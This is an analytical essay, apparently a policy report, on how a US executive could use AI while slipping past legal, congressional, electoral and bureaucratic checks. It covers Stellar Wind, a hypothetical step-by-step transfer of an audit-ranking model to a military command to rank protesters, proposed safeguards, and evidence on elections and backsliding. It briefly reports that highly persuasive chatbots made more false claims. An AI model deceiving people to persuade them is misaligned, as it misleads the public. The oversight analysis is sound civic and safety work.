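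Emergency laws can expand the executive's powers quickly. Under a 1976 law, a president who declares a national emergency can use special powers in more than a hundred statutes. Rozenshtein counts over 40 emergencies still in force. He imagines a foreign AI attack on the power grid. Within hours, the president invokes a 1977 law on foreign transactions and the Defense Production Act, and AI begins monitoring network traffic and screening payments. The monitoring continues indefinitely, though the attack ends within 48 hours. The president's own AI systems might be used to assess whether the threat continues.

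That scenario is plausible, but those two laws would not make all of it legal. The Defense Production Act could give the Pentagon priority access to computing power, but it does not authorise anyone to read Americans' messages without a warrant. The Supreme Court read the 1977 law narrowly in the tariff case. A president would therefore need another legal argument for the surveillance, or would have to keep it secret enough to avoid defending its legality.

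Presidents can also avoid a legal limit by redefining the word that triggers it. US forces began bombing Libya on 19 March 2011, and the War Powers Resolution's 60-day limit ran out in May. Lawyers at the Pentagon and the Justice Department thought President Obama had to end or scale back the operation. He sided with his White House counsel and the State Department's legal adviser, Harold Koh, who argued that the bombing did not amount to "hostilities". Koh told senators that the mission and the use of force were limited, that US troops faced little danger and that escalation was unlikely. On 24 June the House refused to authorise the operation by 295 votes to 123, but the same day it rejected a bill to restrict funding for it. The campaign continued until October.

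Koh's point about danger to US troops matters most for AI, because unmanned weapons can nearly eliminate that danger. The Trump administration made a similar argument in autumn 2025 about its strikes on suspected drug boats, whose crews could not hit back. Under this reading, a long campaign by autonomous drones might never start the 60-day clock, even if it killed many people.

The president must approve each covert action in a written finding, and the law forbids covert action intended to influence American politics or media. But "traditional military activities" are exempt from those rules, and in 2018 Congress put secret military cyber operations in that category. The Pentagon must still tell the armed services committees about sensitive ones, generally within 48 hours. A military command can therefore use AI agents to break into a foreign network without the written presidential finding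 that the CIA would need.

Commanders can also delegate authority to a machine in advance. Since 1980, the US Navy has used guns that can detect and fire at incoming missiles on their own, and an officer decides when to switch them on. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, highly automated Patriot missile batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three people, though nobody had chosen to attack friendly forces. With fast systems, the main decision an outsider can review is the one to switch them on, which may come long before the harm. This is hard to avoid in missile defence, but a standing order could just as easily cover less urgent work, such as choosing whom to investigate.

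### Using military AI at home

The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 makes it a crime to use the armed forces to enforce the law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. The Insurrection Act of 1807 allows this use in several situations. A president can send troops at a state's request, or without one if unlawful resistance makes it impracticable to enforce federal law through the courts. Congress does not have to approve the deployment, and the Act sets no time limit on it. Eisenhower used the Act in 1957 to protect black students at a school in Little Rock, Arkansas, after the governor had tried to keep them out.

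Invoking the Act lifts the ban on soldiers enforcing the law, but it does not suspend free speech or the need for warrants. A military command might not need the Act at all, because a separate law lets the forces give police relevant information that they collected during normal operations. The command could pass on names from the ranking model without deploying any soldiers.

The Army has kept lists of critics before. In the late 1960s, about 1,500 plainclothes Army agents watched protesters, and the Army kept files on some 100,000 Americans. Christopher Pyle, a former Army intelligence officer, exposed the programme in January 1970. Senate hearings followed, and the Army shut it down. In 1972 the Supreme Court dismissed a lawsuit over the surveillance by five votes to four because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific enough injury. The leak and the senators, rather than the courts, stopped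 the programme. An AI system could do the same surveillance with so few people that there might be no one to expose it.

### The surveillance programme that began in 2001

On 4 October 2001, three weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush authorised the NSA to intercept some Americans' international calls and emails without warrants if it suspected a link to terrorism. The programme, known as Stellar Wind, also collected records of domestic calls and internet messages in bulk. A 1978 law required an order from a special surveillance court to intercept such calls and emails, but Bush's lawyers argued that the commander in chief could override that law in wartime.

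Few people knew about the programme, so few could object. John Yoo, a deputy in the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, wrote the opinions that called it lawful, but the head of his office was not told about it. Attorney General John Ashcroft approved the programme on the day he first heard about it. The White House briefed the leaders of the two intelligence committees later that month, but they could not consult their colleagues or staff. In July 2003 Senator Jay Rockefeller wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not properly evaluate what he had heard. The surveillance court's presiding judge learned of the programme in January 2002, but most of the other judges found out from the newspapers.

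The first correction came from inside the Justice Department. Bush had to renew the programme about every 45 days, and the attorney general, John Ashcroft, certified each renewal. Jack Goldsmith, who took over the Office of Legal Counsel in October 2003, concluded with a colleague that part of the programme lacked a sound legal basis. By March 2004 Ashcroft was in hospital, and his deputy, James Comey, refused to certify the next renewal. On 10 March the White House counsel, Alberto Gonzales, and the chief of staff, Andrew Card, went to Ashcroft's bedside to get his approval, but he also refused.

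Bush renewed the programme the next day with Gonzales's signature instead. Comey, FBI Director Robert Mueller and several others prepared to resign, and on 12 March Bush agreed to make changes. The NSA stopped collecting internet records in bulk until July, when the surveillance court approved the practice under a different law.

The public learned about the interceptions on 16 December 2005 from *The New York Times*, which had held the story for over a year at the White House's request. A judge ruled the programme unlawful in August 2006, but an appeals court dismissed the case because the plaintiffs could not prove that anyone had listened to them. The administration brought the interceptions under court orders in January 2007. In 2008 Congress passed Section 702, which made much of the surveillance legal, and gave the phone companies immunity from lawsuits. Bulk collection of phone records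 continued under secret court orders until November 2015.

Insiders took 29 months to force a change, the public did not find out for more than four years, and the last part of the original programme did not end for 14 years. Rockefeller knew early enough to act, but could do little without experts or allies. Bush's renewal of the programme showed that Comey had no power to stop it. Comey still forced a change because a wave of resignations in an election year would have been impossible to hide. The threat of resignations would not have worked if software had done the legal review.

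### The double black box

AI would make such a programme harder to judge even for people who knew about it. Deeks calls this the "double black box", in which an opaque model (the inner box) is hidden by official secrecy (the outer box).

Overseers have to get past both government secrecy and the opacity of the AI model, and the usual remedy for one does not fix the other. A senator with a clearance can get past the secrecy but may find only a score beside someone's name, and Rozenshtein notes that congressional staff lack the expertise to evaluate it. A university researcher might know how to test the model but has no clearance to see it. Investigators could at least ask the officials behind Stellar Wind what they had been thinking, but questioning officials under oath about an AI system's choices may not help, since the person in charge may not know why the system chose one name over another.

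Machine speed makes this worse. Rozenshtein points out that cyber operations and autonomous engagements can finish within milliseconds, which leaves only review afterwards.

He probably overstates how opaque the inner box is. A court's experts, for example, could expose bias by rerunning the model on altered files, without explaining every calculation. But investigators would need the exact version of the model, the data and a clearance, and the executive controls all three. Secrecy is therefore the more serious obstacle, and Congress can address it without waiting for a scientific breakthrough.

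### Moving the ranking model to a military command

Suppose a tax agency uses an AI model to rank returns for audit. The White House suspects that foreign money is paying for protests, so it wants a military intelligence command to have the model too. An agreement between two officials can be enough to share software, whereas moving a whole agency between departments would generally require a law.

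| Step | Check lost | Check that remains |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The command takes over the software | The tax agency's managers and its chief AI officer | Tax law, which makes it a crime to hand over returns without legal authority |
| 2. The Pentagon labels it a national security system | The civilian impact assessment, public inventory and appeals | The Privacy Act's limits on recording political speech |
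| 3. An official classifies the project | The press, most possible plaintiffs and nearly all of Congress | Cleared committee members, and the inspector general unless the secretary intervenes |
| 4. Service members replace the civilian analysts | Staff who can simply quit | Military lawyers and the duty to refuse patently illegal orders |
| 5. The commander issues a standing order to rank protesters | Approval of each search | Logs, if someone outside the command can read them |
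| 6. The command sends names to the police | The command's own limits on what happens next | Judges, wherever the police need a warrant or bring a charge |
| 7. The president invokes the Insurrection Act | The ban on soldiers enforcing the law | Constitutional rights, Congress's control of money, and elections |

None of these steps repeals a law, and the first two would look like routine paperwork. The third does the most damage because it hides the others.

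The best chance to stop the transfer is at the first step, while civilian staff still hold the data and know why they collected it. In a similar case in April 2025, the tax service agreed to share taxpayers' addresses with immigration officials, and its acting head, Melanie Krause, decided to leave. A federal judge blocked the sharing in November, but the agency had already handed over tens of thousands of addresses.

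### What still constrains the armed forces

A president who wanted to use AI against opponents at home might get further with a civilian police agency than with the military. Military officers train in the law of armed conflict, keep detailed records and have lawyers on their staffs. After the scandals of the 1970s, the Pentagon adopted rules that restrict what its intelligence units may collect about Americans. The Posse Comitatus Act limits the use of soldiers in domestic law enforcement, but it does not apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which already has tens of thousands of officers who can make arrests.

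Professional norms have restrained a president recently. In June 2020 Trump considered using the Insurrection Act against protests over the police killing of George Floyd. Defense Secretary Mark Esper publicly opposed this, and Trump did not invoke the Act. But Trump dismissed Esper that November, and a later president would know to choose a more compliant secretary.

Congress has more control over large military projects than over software. The Constitution bars it from funding the Army for more than two years at a time. The administration's budget request for 2027 includes about $54 billion for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government Contracts. Building a robot army on that scale would require many votes in Congress.

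### What exists in Washington now

The Super Intelligence Force is a task force, not an armed service as its name suggests. Creating a service takes an act of Congress, as creating the Space Force did in 2019. The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, leads it. According to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026), the other members are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They report to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

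Trump gave the Super Intelligence Force the job of "coordinating the effort of the Federal Government" to keep America ahead in AI, according to ABC News' *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force* (2026). The task force has no known troops, weapons or models of its own, but its members' own jobs give them considerable power over intelligence, military technology and federal staff. Presidents often refuse to let White House aides such as Wiles testify to Congress, so the new committee chairs will probably learn more by questioning Clayton. *After Good Faith* (Curlee, 2026) argues that Congress should demand answers about an "assault on the intelligence community".

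Hegseth announced the planned Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, with "service-like authorities" to speed up the use of drones and robots (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). A four-star officer would lead it. Each service would set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

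An internal Pentagon memo of 30 November requires the team planning the Autonomous Warfare Command to discuss the command's buying powers with Congress by the end of December and send Trump its choice of commander by 7 January. The command should start operating by 1 October 2027. If Congress does not pass the necessary legislation, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to the memo (Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

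Existing law already lets a president establish combatant commands, and Trump re-established Space Command that way in 2019. Vincent's claim that a new command of this kind requires a statute may therefore overstate Congress's power. Congress has more control over whether a command gets special powers over budgets, purchasing and careers, which it gave Special Operations Command by statute. The Senate must also confirm a four-star commander, and the nomination will probably reach it after the opposition takes control of the chamber. Appointing an acting commander or creating a smaller organisation under an existing command would weaken both forms of leverage.

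The Pentagon has centralised much of its drone buying. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* lets one manager direct how the services buy these systems, though only "to the extent authorized by law". According to GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document*, Hegseth has also told the department's AI office to make full use of "statutory and delegated authorities", including faster acceptance of security approvals that another office has already given. One approval can then allow many uses.

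Critics think the new command is meant to avoid oversight. In *Pete Hegseth's Military of the Future* (Turse, 2026), Gabe Murphy of Taxpayers for Common Sense says Hegseth wants to cut out oversight by deploying untested weapons. The Pentagon argues that the war in Ukraine has shown how quickly drone warfare changes, and that a slow buyer ends up with obsolete equipment. Both accounts could be true. Nothing published so far gives the command a domestic role or control of general-purpose models, so the ranking model would more likely end up with military intelligence.

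It is also getting harder to tell who runs the Pentagon's AI. In September, Trump ordered agencies to call AI "super intelligence", and the AI office became the Super Intelligence Office. The new name does not change the law, but the office's website now names only two officials, and spokespeople would not confirm who manages the Maven Smart System, its main AI platform for command and intelligence, according to *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

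### Safeguards that could survive a chain of command

Civilian custody of bombs under the 1946 arrangement worked for a few years, partly because a bomb can be in only one place. Someone can copy an AI model in minutes, and nobody can then be sure of retrieving every copy. A modern version of the arrangement would keep the model's weights in a civilian data centre and make the armed forces send their requests there. The civilian staff would see any unusual request, but the forces would depend on a connection that a wartime commander could not risk losing.

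This protects mainly against commanders who act on their own. The president could still order the civilian agency to comply, as the 1946 Act allowed, and after the *Slaughter* decision Congress may be unable to protect the agency's leaders from being fired.

Requiring a second person's consent would constrain the president only if that person were independent. In 2018, Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed that before a president could use nuclear weapons first, the defense secretary should have to confirm the order and the attorney general its legality. Both work for the president, so their consent would be a modest check, though Comey's refusal shows that it can matter. For AI used on Americans at home, a judge would be a better choice. Surveillance law already allows for emergencies by letting the attorney general approve a wiretap at once, but requires an application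 to the court within seven days.

Forethought suggests limiting the amount of autonomous force that any one person can command. Suppose the military has 10,000 armed drones and a plotter needs 1,000 of them. Without a limit, one willing commander might be enough. If nobody can control more than 100, the plotter needs ten commanders. If 30 percent of commanders are willing, the plotter would have to approach about 33 to find ten, and about 23 would refuse. If each person who refuses has a one in five chance of reporting the plot, the chance that nobody reports it is 0.8²³, or less than 1 percent.

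The limit is less useful against a president, who can give orders openly instead of recruiting people in secret. It would have to bind the president and senior commanders too, with software that accepts orders only through the separate officers. It would also fail if all 100 officers approved whatever one AI planner recommended. Even so, it would put people back into the chain of command without slowing each drone's response to an attack. Forethought also mentions geofencing, which stops a weapon from working in certain places, such as inside the United States. That safeguard depends on who controls the software updates, because they could remove the restriction.

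How well an expiry date limits executive power depends on who can renew it. National emergencies lapse after a year unless the president renews them, and presidents have renewed the one Carter declared over Iran in 1979 every year since. Stellar Wind expired about every 45 days, but the same few officials kept renewing it until new lawyers reviewed it. The 2001 authorisation to use force against those behind the September 11 attacks has no end date, and Rozenshtein notes that presidents still rely on it for operations on several continents. If permission to use AI lapsed unless Congress renewed it, as suggested earlier, the executive could not extend its own permission.

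Forethought wants someone to draft such rules before a crisis, since governments in a hurry tend to adopt whatever plan already exists. The request for special powers for the Autonomous Warfare Command gives Congress an early chance to set them. Congress could grant the purchasing powers for two years at a time, limit the force per commander, and ban domestic use without a judge's approval. The administration would then have to choose between accepting those conditions and relying on what the secretary can delegate.

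## Whether elections restrain an executive

Voters can vote out a leader whom courts, officials and the legislature have failed to stop. They need no security clearance and answer to no chain of command. But elections come only every few years, and voters judge a government's whole record, in which its use of AI may be a minor item.

### How an election constrains a leader

| Mechanism | What it needs | Where it is weak |
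|---|---|---|
| **Fear of losing.** The leader avoids an abuse because voters might punish it. | Voters who would find out and would care enough to switch | Secret programmes, safe majorities, and leaders who cannot stand again |
| **Replacement.** A new leader takes over and can end the abuse. | An honest count, and a loser who leaves | Successors who would like to keep the system for themselves |
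| **Transfer of the legislature.** Opponents win the legislature while the leader stays. | Separate elections, and a legislature with powers worth having | Britain and Germany, where one election normally settles both |

Of these, only the fear of losing an election can prevent an abuse, but it also requires the most from voters. Replacing a government requires less, because people who vote it out over food prices may also end a surveillance programme they have never heard of.

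All three depend on officials who count the votes honestly. States and counties run American elections, so a president who wants to change the count has to persuade people outside the executive's chain of command. On 2 January 2021 Trump asked Georgia's secretary of state, Brad Raffensperger, to "find" enough votes to reverse his defeat there, and Raffensperger, a fellow Republican, refused.

Tampering can also backfire. In 2019 Turkey's election board annulled opposition candidate Ekrem İmamoğlu's narrow win in the Istanbul mayoral race. He won the rerun by about 800,000 votes, though he has been in jail since March 2025. In *Voting Against Autocracy*, Svolik (2023) uses that rerun to distinguish voters who switch sides from those who turn out in protest and those who stay at home.

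### Do voters punish undemocratic conduct?

The best-known evidence is Graham and Svolik's *Democracy in America* (2020). In 2018 they asked 1,691 Americans to choose between imaginary candidates for a state legislature in 16 pairs. The researchers varied each candidate's party, policies, age and profession at random. In some pairs one candidate also held an undemocratic position, such as closing polling stations in the other party's areas or telling the governor to ignore rulings by the other party's judges. The descriptions did not call these positions undemocratic, but the vast majority of respondents had recognised them as such in an earlier round of the survey.

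Taking an undemocratic position cut a hypothetical candidate's average vote share among survey respondents from 50 percent to 38.3 percent. The loss was only 3.5 points in pairings that resembled real contests, where party and policy usually go together. About 13 percent of respondents who would otherwise have backed their own party's candidate switched when that candidate took an undemocratic position. Respondents punished candidates more severely for extramarital affairs and unpaid taxes than for attacks on democracy.

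A loss of 3.5 points can still decide a close race. If all those voters go to the opponent, a candidate heading for a 53–47 win loses 49.5–50.5, but one heading for a 60–40 win still wins easily. Respondents were also fairly lenient toward a governor who ruled by executive order, and harsher toward one who prosecuted journalists. A president would probably put AI to a new use by executive order.

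Graham and Svolik explain the leniency with a simple model. On a single policy issue, a voter's satisfaction with a candidate is

−a(x − p)² − δM

Here x is the policy the voter wants, p is the candidate's policy, and a is how much the voter cares about the difference. M is 1 if the candidate is undemocratic and 0 if not, and δ is how much the voter values democracy.

Suppose policies run from 0 to 10, a is 1 and δ is 8. If the candidates stand at 3 and 7, voters between 4 and 6 always choose the more democratic one. If the candidates move apart to 1 and 9, only voters between 4.5 and 5.5 always choose the more democratic one. If voters are spread evenly along the scale, that group shrinks from 20 percent of the electorate to 10 percent, even though voters value democracy as much as before.

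A real election gave similar results. In May 2017, the day before Montana's special election for the US House, the Republican candidate, Greg Gianforte, assaulted a reporter. Many people had already voted by post, which allowed a comparison with those who voted on election day. Voters crossed party lines to punish Gianforte only in moderate precincts, and he won by six points.

### Replications and criticisms

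Voters in other experiments also punish undemocratic candidates to some degree. Brailey, Hepplewhite and Moser rechecked Kristian Frederiksen's candidate experiments in five countries and got the same results. Scoggins (2022), in *When Are Democracies at Risk of Democratic Decline*, found that voters reliably punish such candidates across the experiments as a whole, but warned that the average obscures an important subset of contests.

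A stronger criticism is that real leaders weaken democracy step by step, and voters can change their minds along the way. Yeung (2025), in *Dynamic Democratic Backsliding*, presented 4,234 Americans with a hypothetical governor who belonged to their party and shared their policy views. After each of six actions by the governor, participants said whether they would vote for removal in a recall election. Over 80 percent eventually said they would if the governor kept violating democratic principles, but so did 60 percent if the governor's actions were merely controversial. The undemocratic conduct therefore added about 21 percentage points.

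The order of the actions also mattered. When the governor began with the worst one, 52 percent voted for removal immediately, compared with 30 percent when the governor began with the mildest. An executive that used the ranking model on suspected spies, then on smugglers, and only later on critics would probably keep its supporters for longer. A recall is also an easy way to punish someone because it doesn't require a vote for the other party, but Americans cannot recall a president.

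Two other studies suggest that asking people simply to choose between candidates understates the penalty. Huang, Lovett and Helmke found that it rose from 11 to 17.9 percent when people voted in several races at once, presumably because they could reject one candidate and still support their party elsewhere. Aarslew (2026), in *How Violations of Electoral Integrity Undermine Partisan Attachments*, found that few people would vote against their own party for subverting an election, but many felt less attached to the party. Their attachment weakened mainly when a source on their own side reported the violation. A leak about government AI may therefore do a president little political harm if it appears only in newspapers that the president's supporters distrust.

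Surveys may exaggerate how much voters punish misconduct at the polls. Incerti combined experiments on corruption and found that it reduced support for politicians by about 32 points in surveys but had no effect on average in field experiments. Some of the field experiments may have used weak treatments, so the true effect could lie in between. People also disagree about what counts as undemocratic conduct. In a Polish experiment by Natasha Wunsch, Marc Jacob and Laurenz Derksen, described by PoliSciData, voters' ideas of democracy affected whether they recognised such conduct at all.

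### The US midterms of 3 November 2026

Trump had urged Republicans to "pretend I'm on the ballot", according to AsiaOne's *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses* (2026). The Democrats then won both chambers, winning Senate races in states as Republican as Texas and Kansas. Trump had never before faced a Congress that the opposition fully controlled.

Republicans had tried to protect themselves by redrawing House districts, but this backfired, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate in Midterm Rebuke to Trump* (2026). Spreading a party's voters over more districts wins extra seats in an ordinary year but leaves thinner majorities that a large swing can overturn.

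There is little sign that views on AI swayed many votes in the 2026 midterms. In a Pew Research Center survey of June 2025, half of US adults said AI's growing use made them more concerned than excited, and a tenth said the reverse. But the Associated Press's survey of midterm voters found that democracy, fatigue with Trump and the cost of living were among the top issues, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win Control of House and Senate in Midterm Rebuke to Trump* (2026). Most accounts of the result stress the Iran war and prices. Voters concerned about democracy may have had surveillance in mind, but the reported results don't show this.

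The election still affects who oversees government AI. From January 2027 the Democrats can investigate the administration, reject its nominees and bargain over major bills. Representative Adam Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, wants to impeach Trump and Hegseth.

Trump keeps command of the armed forces, and his directives on AI remain in force. He can veto any new limit Congress passes, and the Democrats alone cannot override him. Republicans also control Congress until January, and by then they may already have passed a bill on their terms to fund the government beyond December.

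Trump accepted his party's defeat. He said the Democrats had done "a good job" and blamed Republican candidates, according to PBS News' *Trump says Democrats 'did a good job'* (2026). He expected to get along with the new majority unless it was "destructive", but added, "I have the power of the veto." His response was much better than in 2020, when he tried to overturn his own defeat. But this time he did not have to leave office, so his response is weak evidence of what a president who lost the White House would do. The vote also did not halt work inside the executive. Four weeks later, the Pentagon was still preparing to launch its Autonomous Warfare Command.

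### Voting out entrenched governments in Poland and Hungary

Poland's Law and Justice party and Hungary's Fidesz weakened their countries' checks on executive power before they lost power. Law and Justice put allies on the Constitutional Tribunal and turned public television into a party mouthpiece. Fidesz rewrote the constitution and the election rules, and its allies controlled much of the press.

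| | Poland, 15 October 2023 | Hungary, 12 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Governing party's time in power | 8 years | 16 years |
| Its share of the vote | 35.4% | 38.6% |
| Seats won by the incoming government | 248 of 460, split between three alliances | 141 of 199, all for one party |
| Turnout | 74.4% | 79.6% |
| Could the winners change the constitution alone? | No | Yes |

Both governments left office after losing elections. In Poland, President Andrzej Duda, an ally of Law and Justice, let the party try to form a government first, which delayed Donald Tusk's coalition until December. In Hungary, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán congratulated his opponent, Péter Magyar, after the preliminary results, according to OSW (2026), a Polish research centre.

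Tusk's government could undo what ministers had the power to change. It replaced the managers of public television within a week and joined the European Public Prosecutor's Office. The European Commission cleared the way for the release of up to €137 billion it had withheld over concerns about the rule of law.

The courts were much harder to restore. Changing them required new laws, which Duda could veto or send to the Tribunal that his allies had filled. Overriding a veto takes three-fifths of the votes, or 276 if every member takes part, and the coalition had 248. In June 2025 another candidate backed by Law and Justice, Karol Nawrocki, narrowly won the presidency. Tusk's ministers therefore had to choose between leaving some of their predecessors' changes in place and stretching the law to remove them. They used company law to take over public television, and critics called the takeover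 illegal.

Magyar faced far fewer obstacles. His Tisza party won 53.18 percent of the vote, according to CGTN's *NEO confirms landslide Tisza Party victory in Hungary election* (2026), and the election rules turned that into 71 percent of the seats. Daily News Hungary's *Hungary election 2026* (2026) reports that Political Capital, a Hungarian research institute, thinks Tisza would have won two-thirds of the seats even without the rule that gives the winner extra seats.

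In July, Tisza amended the constitution to remove President Tamás Sulyok, whom Fidesz had chosen. Sulyok signed the amendment and stepped down, saying he had no choice (The Irish Times, *Hungary’s president steps down after new government passes constitutional amendment*, 2026). The new majority also set age limits for constitutional judges (n-tv, *Ungarns Regierungspartei ändert Verfassung fundamental*, 2026). It can repeal Orbán's laws, but repeal doesn't by itself change who owns the newspapers or recover money that has already gone to his allies.

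In 2010, Orbán also won two-thirds of the seats with about 53 percent of the vote, and he used that majority to write a new constitution. *Cutremur pe scena politică din Ungaria* (Stan, 2026) reports that Magyar now wants a new constitution too. A majority large enough to restore every check could also remove them, so Hungary again depends heavily on the winner's restraint.

Elections that favour the incumbent can therefore still remove an executive, at least when the opposition is organised and many people are angry. But these are only two successes, and Turkey's President Erdoğan won re-election in 2023. The two governments that lost also needed people to run the polls and police the streets.

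### Secret programmes and watched opponents

Voters cannot punish an executive for actions they do not know about. *The New York Times* held back its story on Stellar Wind until more than a year after Bush won re-election in November 2004. Men working for Nixon's campaign broke into the Democratic Party's headquarters in June 1972. Nixon won 49 states that November, when most of the Watergate story was still hidden.

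Surveillance can also weaken the opposition before anyone votes. According to Citizen Lab, a research group in Toronto, someone hacked the Polish senator Krzysztof Brejza's phone 33 times in 2019 with the spyware Pegasus, which takes over a phone. He was running the opposition's election campaign at the time. State television broadcast doctored versions of his text messages, and his side lost. An AI system could have read everything on every candidate's phone and given the government a daily summary of the opposition's plans.

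Poland's change of government in 2023 exposed much of this. In April 2024 the new justice minister reported that Polish agencies had used Pegasus against 578 people over six years. Replacing a government is a useful check partly because new ministers can open their predecessors' files. This would work for AI only if the logs of its use survived the handover, and a departing government could delete them.

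### Government persuasion

Rozenshtein imagines a scandal in 2027 in which a White House AI system responds with millions of personalised messages. A parent worried about crime is told that the congressional investigation threatens police budgets, while a neighbour who cares about civil liberties is told that it is a partisan witch hunt. Rozenshtein notes that the First Amendment does not restrict the government's own speech. Congress does forbid agencies to spend money on unauthorised "publicity or propaganda", but its auditors can only report violations.

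Recent experiments show that chatbots can change political opinions. In a study published in *Nature* in December 2025, Hause Lin and colleagues had Americans talk to a model that argued for one of the 2024 presidential candidates. The model that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, while the one that supported Trump moved likely Harris voters about 1.5 points towards him. In Canada and Poland the effects were about ten points.

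Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain, in a study *Science* published the same month. Further training for persuasion made models up to 51 percent more persuasive, while tailoring arguments to each person added less than a percentage point. This suggests that Rozenshtein may worry too much about personal targeting and too little about who has the best-trained model. The most persuasive models also tended to make more false claims.

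Participants in these studies had agreed to have a conversation, whereas most voters would ignore a political chatbot. In 2025 Zhongren Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter would cost $48 to $74 by chatbot and about $100 by ordinary campaigning, but that ordinary campaigning was much easier to expand. Opponents can use chatbots too, and a small change on an opinion scale may not change a vote.

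A government has ways around the problem of attention. It could put its arguments into the AI assistant that people must use to file taxes or claim a benefit. Hungary's government came close to this without advanced AI. Human Rights Watch found that, before the 2022 election, the government sent political messages to people who had given their contact details to register for a Covid vaccine. Governments can also press social media companies to change what users see. In a 2023 experiment that *Nature* published in February 2026, switching X users from a chronological feed to an algorithmic one moved some of their views to the right within seven weeks but did not change their party loyalty.

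Orbán's defeat suggests that such advantages have limits. His side had years of favourable coverage and state advertising, and still lost by more than 14 points.

### Leaders who cannot stand again

The US Constitution bars President Trump from a third term, and the French constitution bars President Macron from standing in 2027, so neither can be voted out at his country's next presidential election. Claudio Ferraz and Frederico Finan found in 2011 that Brazilian mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27 percent less public money than mayors in their last term. Presidents hold a very different office, but the prospect of re-election gives them the same incentive.

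A president's party still has to face the voters. After the midterms, Vice President Vance, who may run in 2028, wrote that "the reason we lost is the war" and challenged anyone to argue that it had been worth it. A potential successor who needs those voters may resist an unpopular use of AI, if they know about it. A last-term leader might also fear prosecution by a hostile successor, which gives the leader some reason to behave well but also to keep the other side out of office.

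### Years between elections, months between models

Americans elect the House every two years and a president every four. Germany normally holds elections every four years, Britain must hold them at least every five, and France elects a president every five. The research group METR estimated in March 2025 that the length of software tasks that AI could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that pace, task length would grow about 11-fold in the two years between House elections and about 380-fold over five years. Voters would be judging a government whose AI systems were very different from those it had when they elected it.

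An executive can also start a programme just after an election, so that supporters have years to get used to it before the next one. By then, opponents may be less able to organise.

Legislatures could reduce this problem by tying permission to use AI to the electoral calendar. If a US permission expired in the March after each congressional election, the newly elected Congress would decide whether to renew it. If it expired in December, the outgoing Congress would decide, including members who had lost their seats.

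## How often democratic checks fail: the evidence on backsliding

Tying AI permissions to the electoral calendar helps only if elections stay fair and the new legislature can still refuse them. Some elected leaders have weakened both of these checks. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding, and their data are the best available evidence of how often several checks fail together.

### How elected leaders weaken checks

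Nancy Bermeo's *On Democratic Backsliding* (2016) finds that open military coups and blatant election-day fraud have become less common since the Cold War, while a slower method she calls executive aggrandizement has become more common. An elected leader weakens the checks on executive power one at a time, usually through laws, referendums or appointments that look legal. Opponents find this hard to fight because there may be no single day on which democracy ends.

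Stephan Haggard and Robert Kaufman, in *The Anatomy of Democratic Backsliding* (2021), compared 16 countries, mostly in Latin America and Eastern Europe but including the United States. They found that polarisation helps elected leaders weaken democratic checks, because voters who fear the other side will tolerate a lot from their own. Control of the legislature helps these leaders more directly, because the body that should investigate them instead passes their laws and approves their judges. Moving in small steps also divides the opposition, whose members disagree over whether any given step is worth fighting.

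Venezuela, which had held competitive elections since 1958, went through most of this under Hugo Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro.

| Year | Event | Check affected |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Voters approved a constituent assembly, which sidelined Congress and wrote a new constitution. | Legislature |
| 2004 | Chávez's majority enlarged the Supreme Court from 20 to 32 judges and filled the new seats with allies. | Courts |
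| 2007 | The government refused to renew the broadcasting licence of RCTV, a critical television station. | Press |
| 2009 | Voters abolished presidential term limits. | Elections |
| 2015 | The opposition won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly. | None. This check worked. |
| 2017 | The Supreme Court announced that it would take over the Assembly's powers. | Legislature |

The court withdrew the worst parts of its 2017 ruling within days, but Maduro then set up another constituent assembly to overrule the elected legislature. Voters had given the opposition control of it 11 years after Chávez packed the court, but the legislature still lacked the power to stop the president.

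The order in which democratic safeguards weaken varies by country, though elections usually deteriorate late. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) calls free expression "often the first 'domino' to fall", and elsewhere lists checks and balances among the first targets. It counts 44 countries that are becoming more autocratic. Governments have increased media censorship in 32 of them and repression of civil society in 30, but have undermined the integrity of elections in only about half. A country can therefore hold fair elections for years after its legislature has stopped scrutinizing the government.

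A volume from the American Academy of Political and Social Science (AAPSS, 2024) describes three routes to executive aggrandizement. In legislative capture, a ruling party uses its majority to rewrite the rules, as Fidesz did in Hungary. In plebiscitary override, the leader bypasses the legislature and appeals directly to voters, as Chávez did. In an executive power grab, the leader acts unilaterally, as Tunisia's president did when he suspended parliament in 2021. A president who used the ranking model against critics by executive order would be closest to a power grab, which needs no legislative vote but depends on the legislature not fighting back.

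### How V-Dem measures democracy

The most detailed democracy scores come from Varieties of Democracy, or V-Dem, a project based at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden. Each year it asks researchers who know a country well to score hundreds of specific features, such as how hard the government tries to censor the media. V-Dem says that five or more experts typically score each feature, so that no single opinion decides the result. A statistical model then combines their scores, adjusting for some experts being harsher than others.

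V-Dem's liberal democracy index runs from 0 to 1. It combines an electoral score, E, with a liberal score, L. The electoral score covers voting, free association and free expression. The liberal score covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and how well the legislature and courts constrain the executive. The formula is

index = 0.25 E^1.585 + 0.25 L + 0.5 × E^1.585 × L

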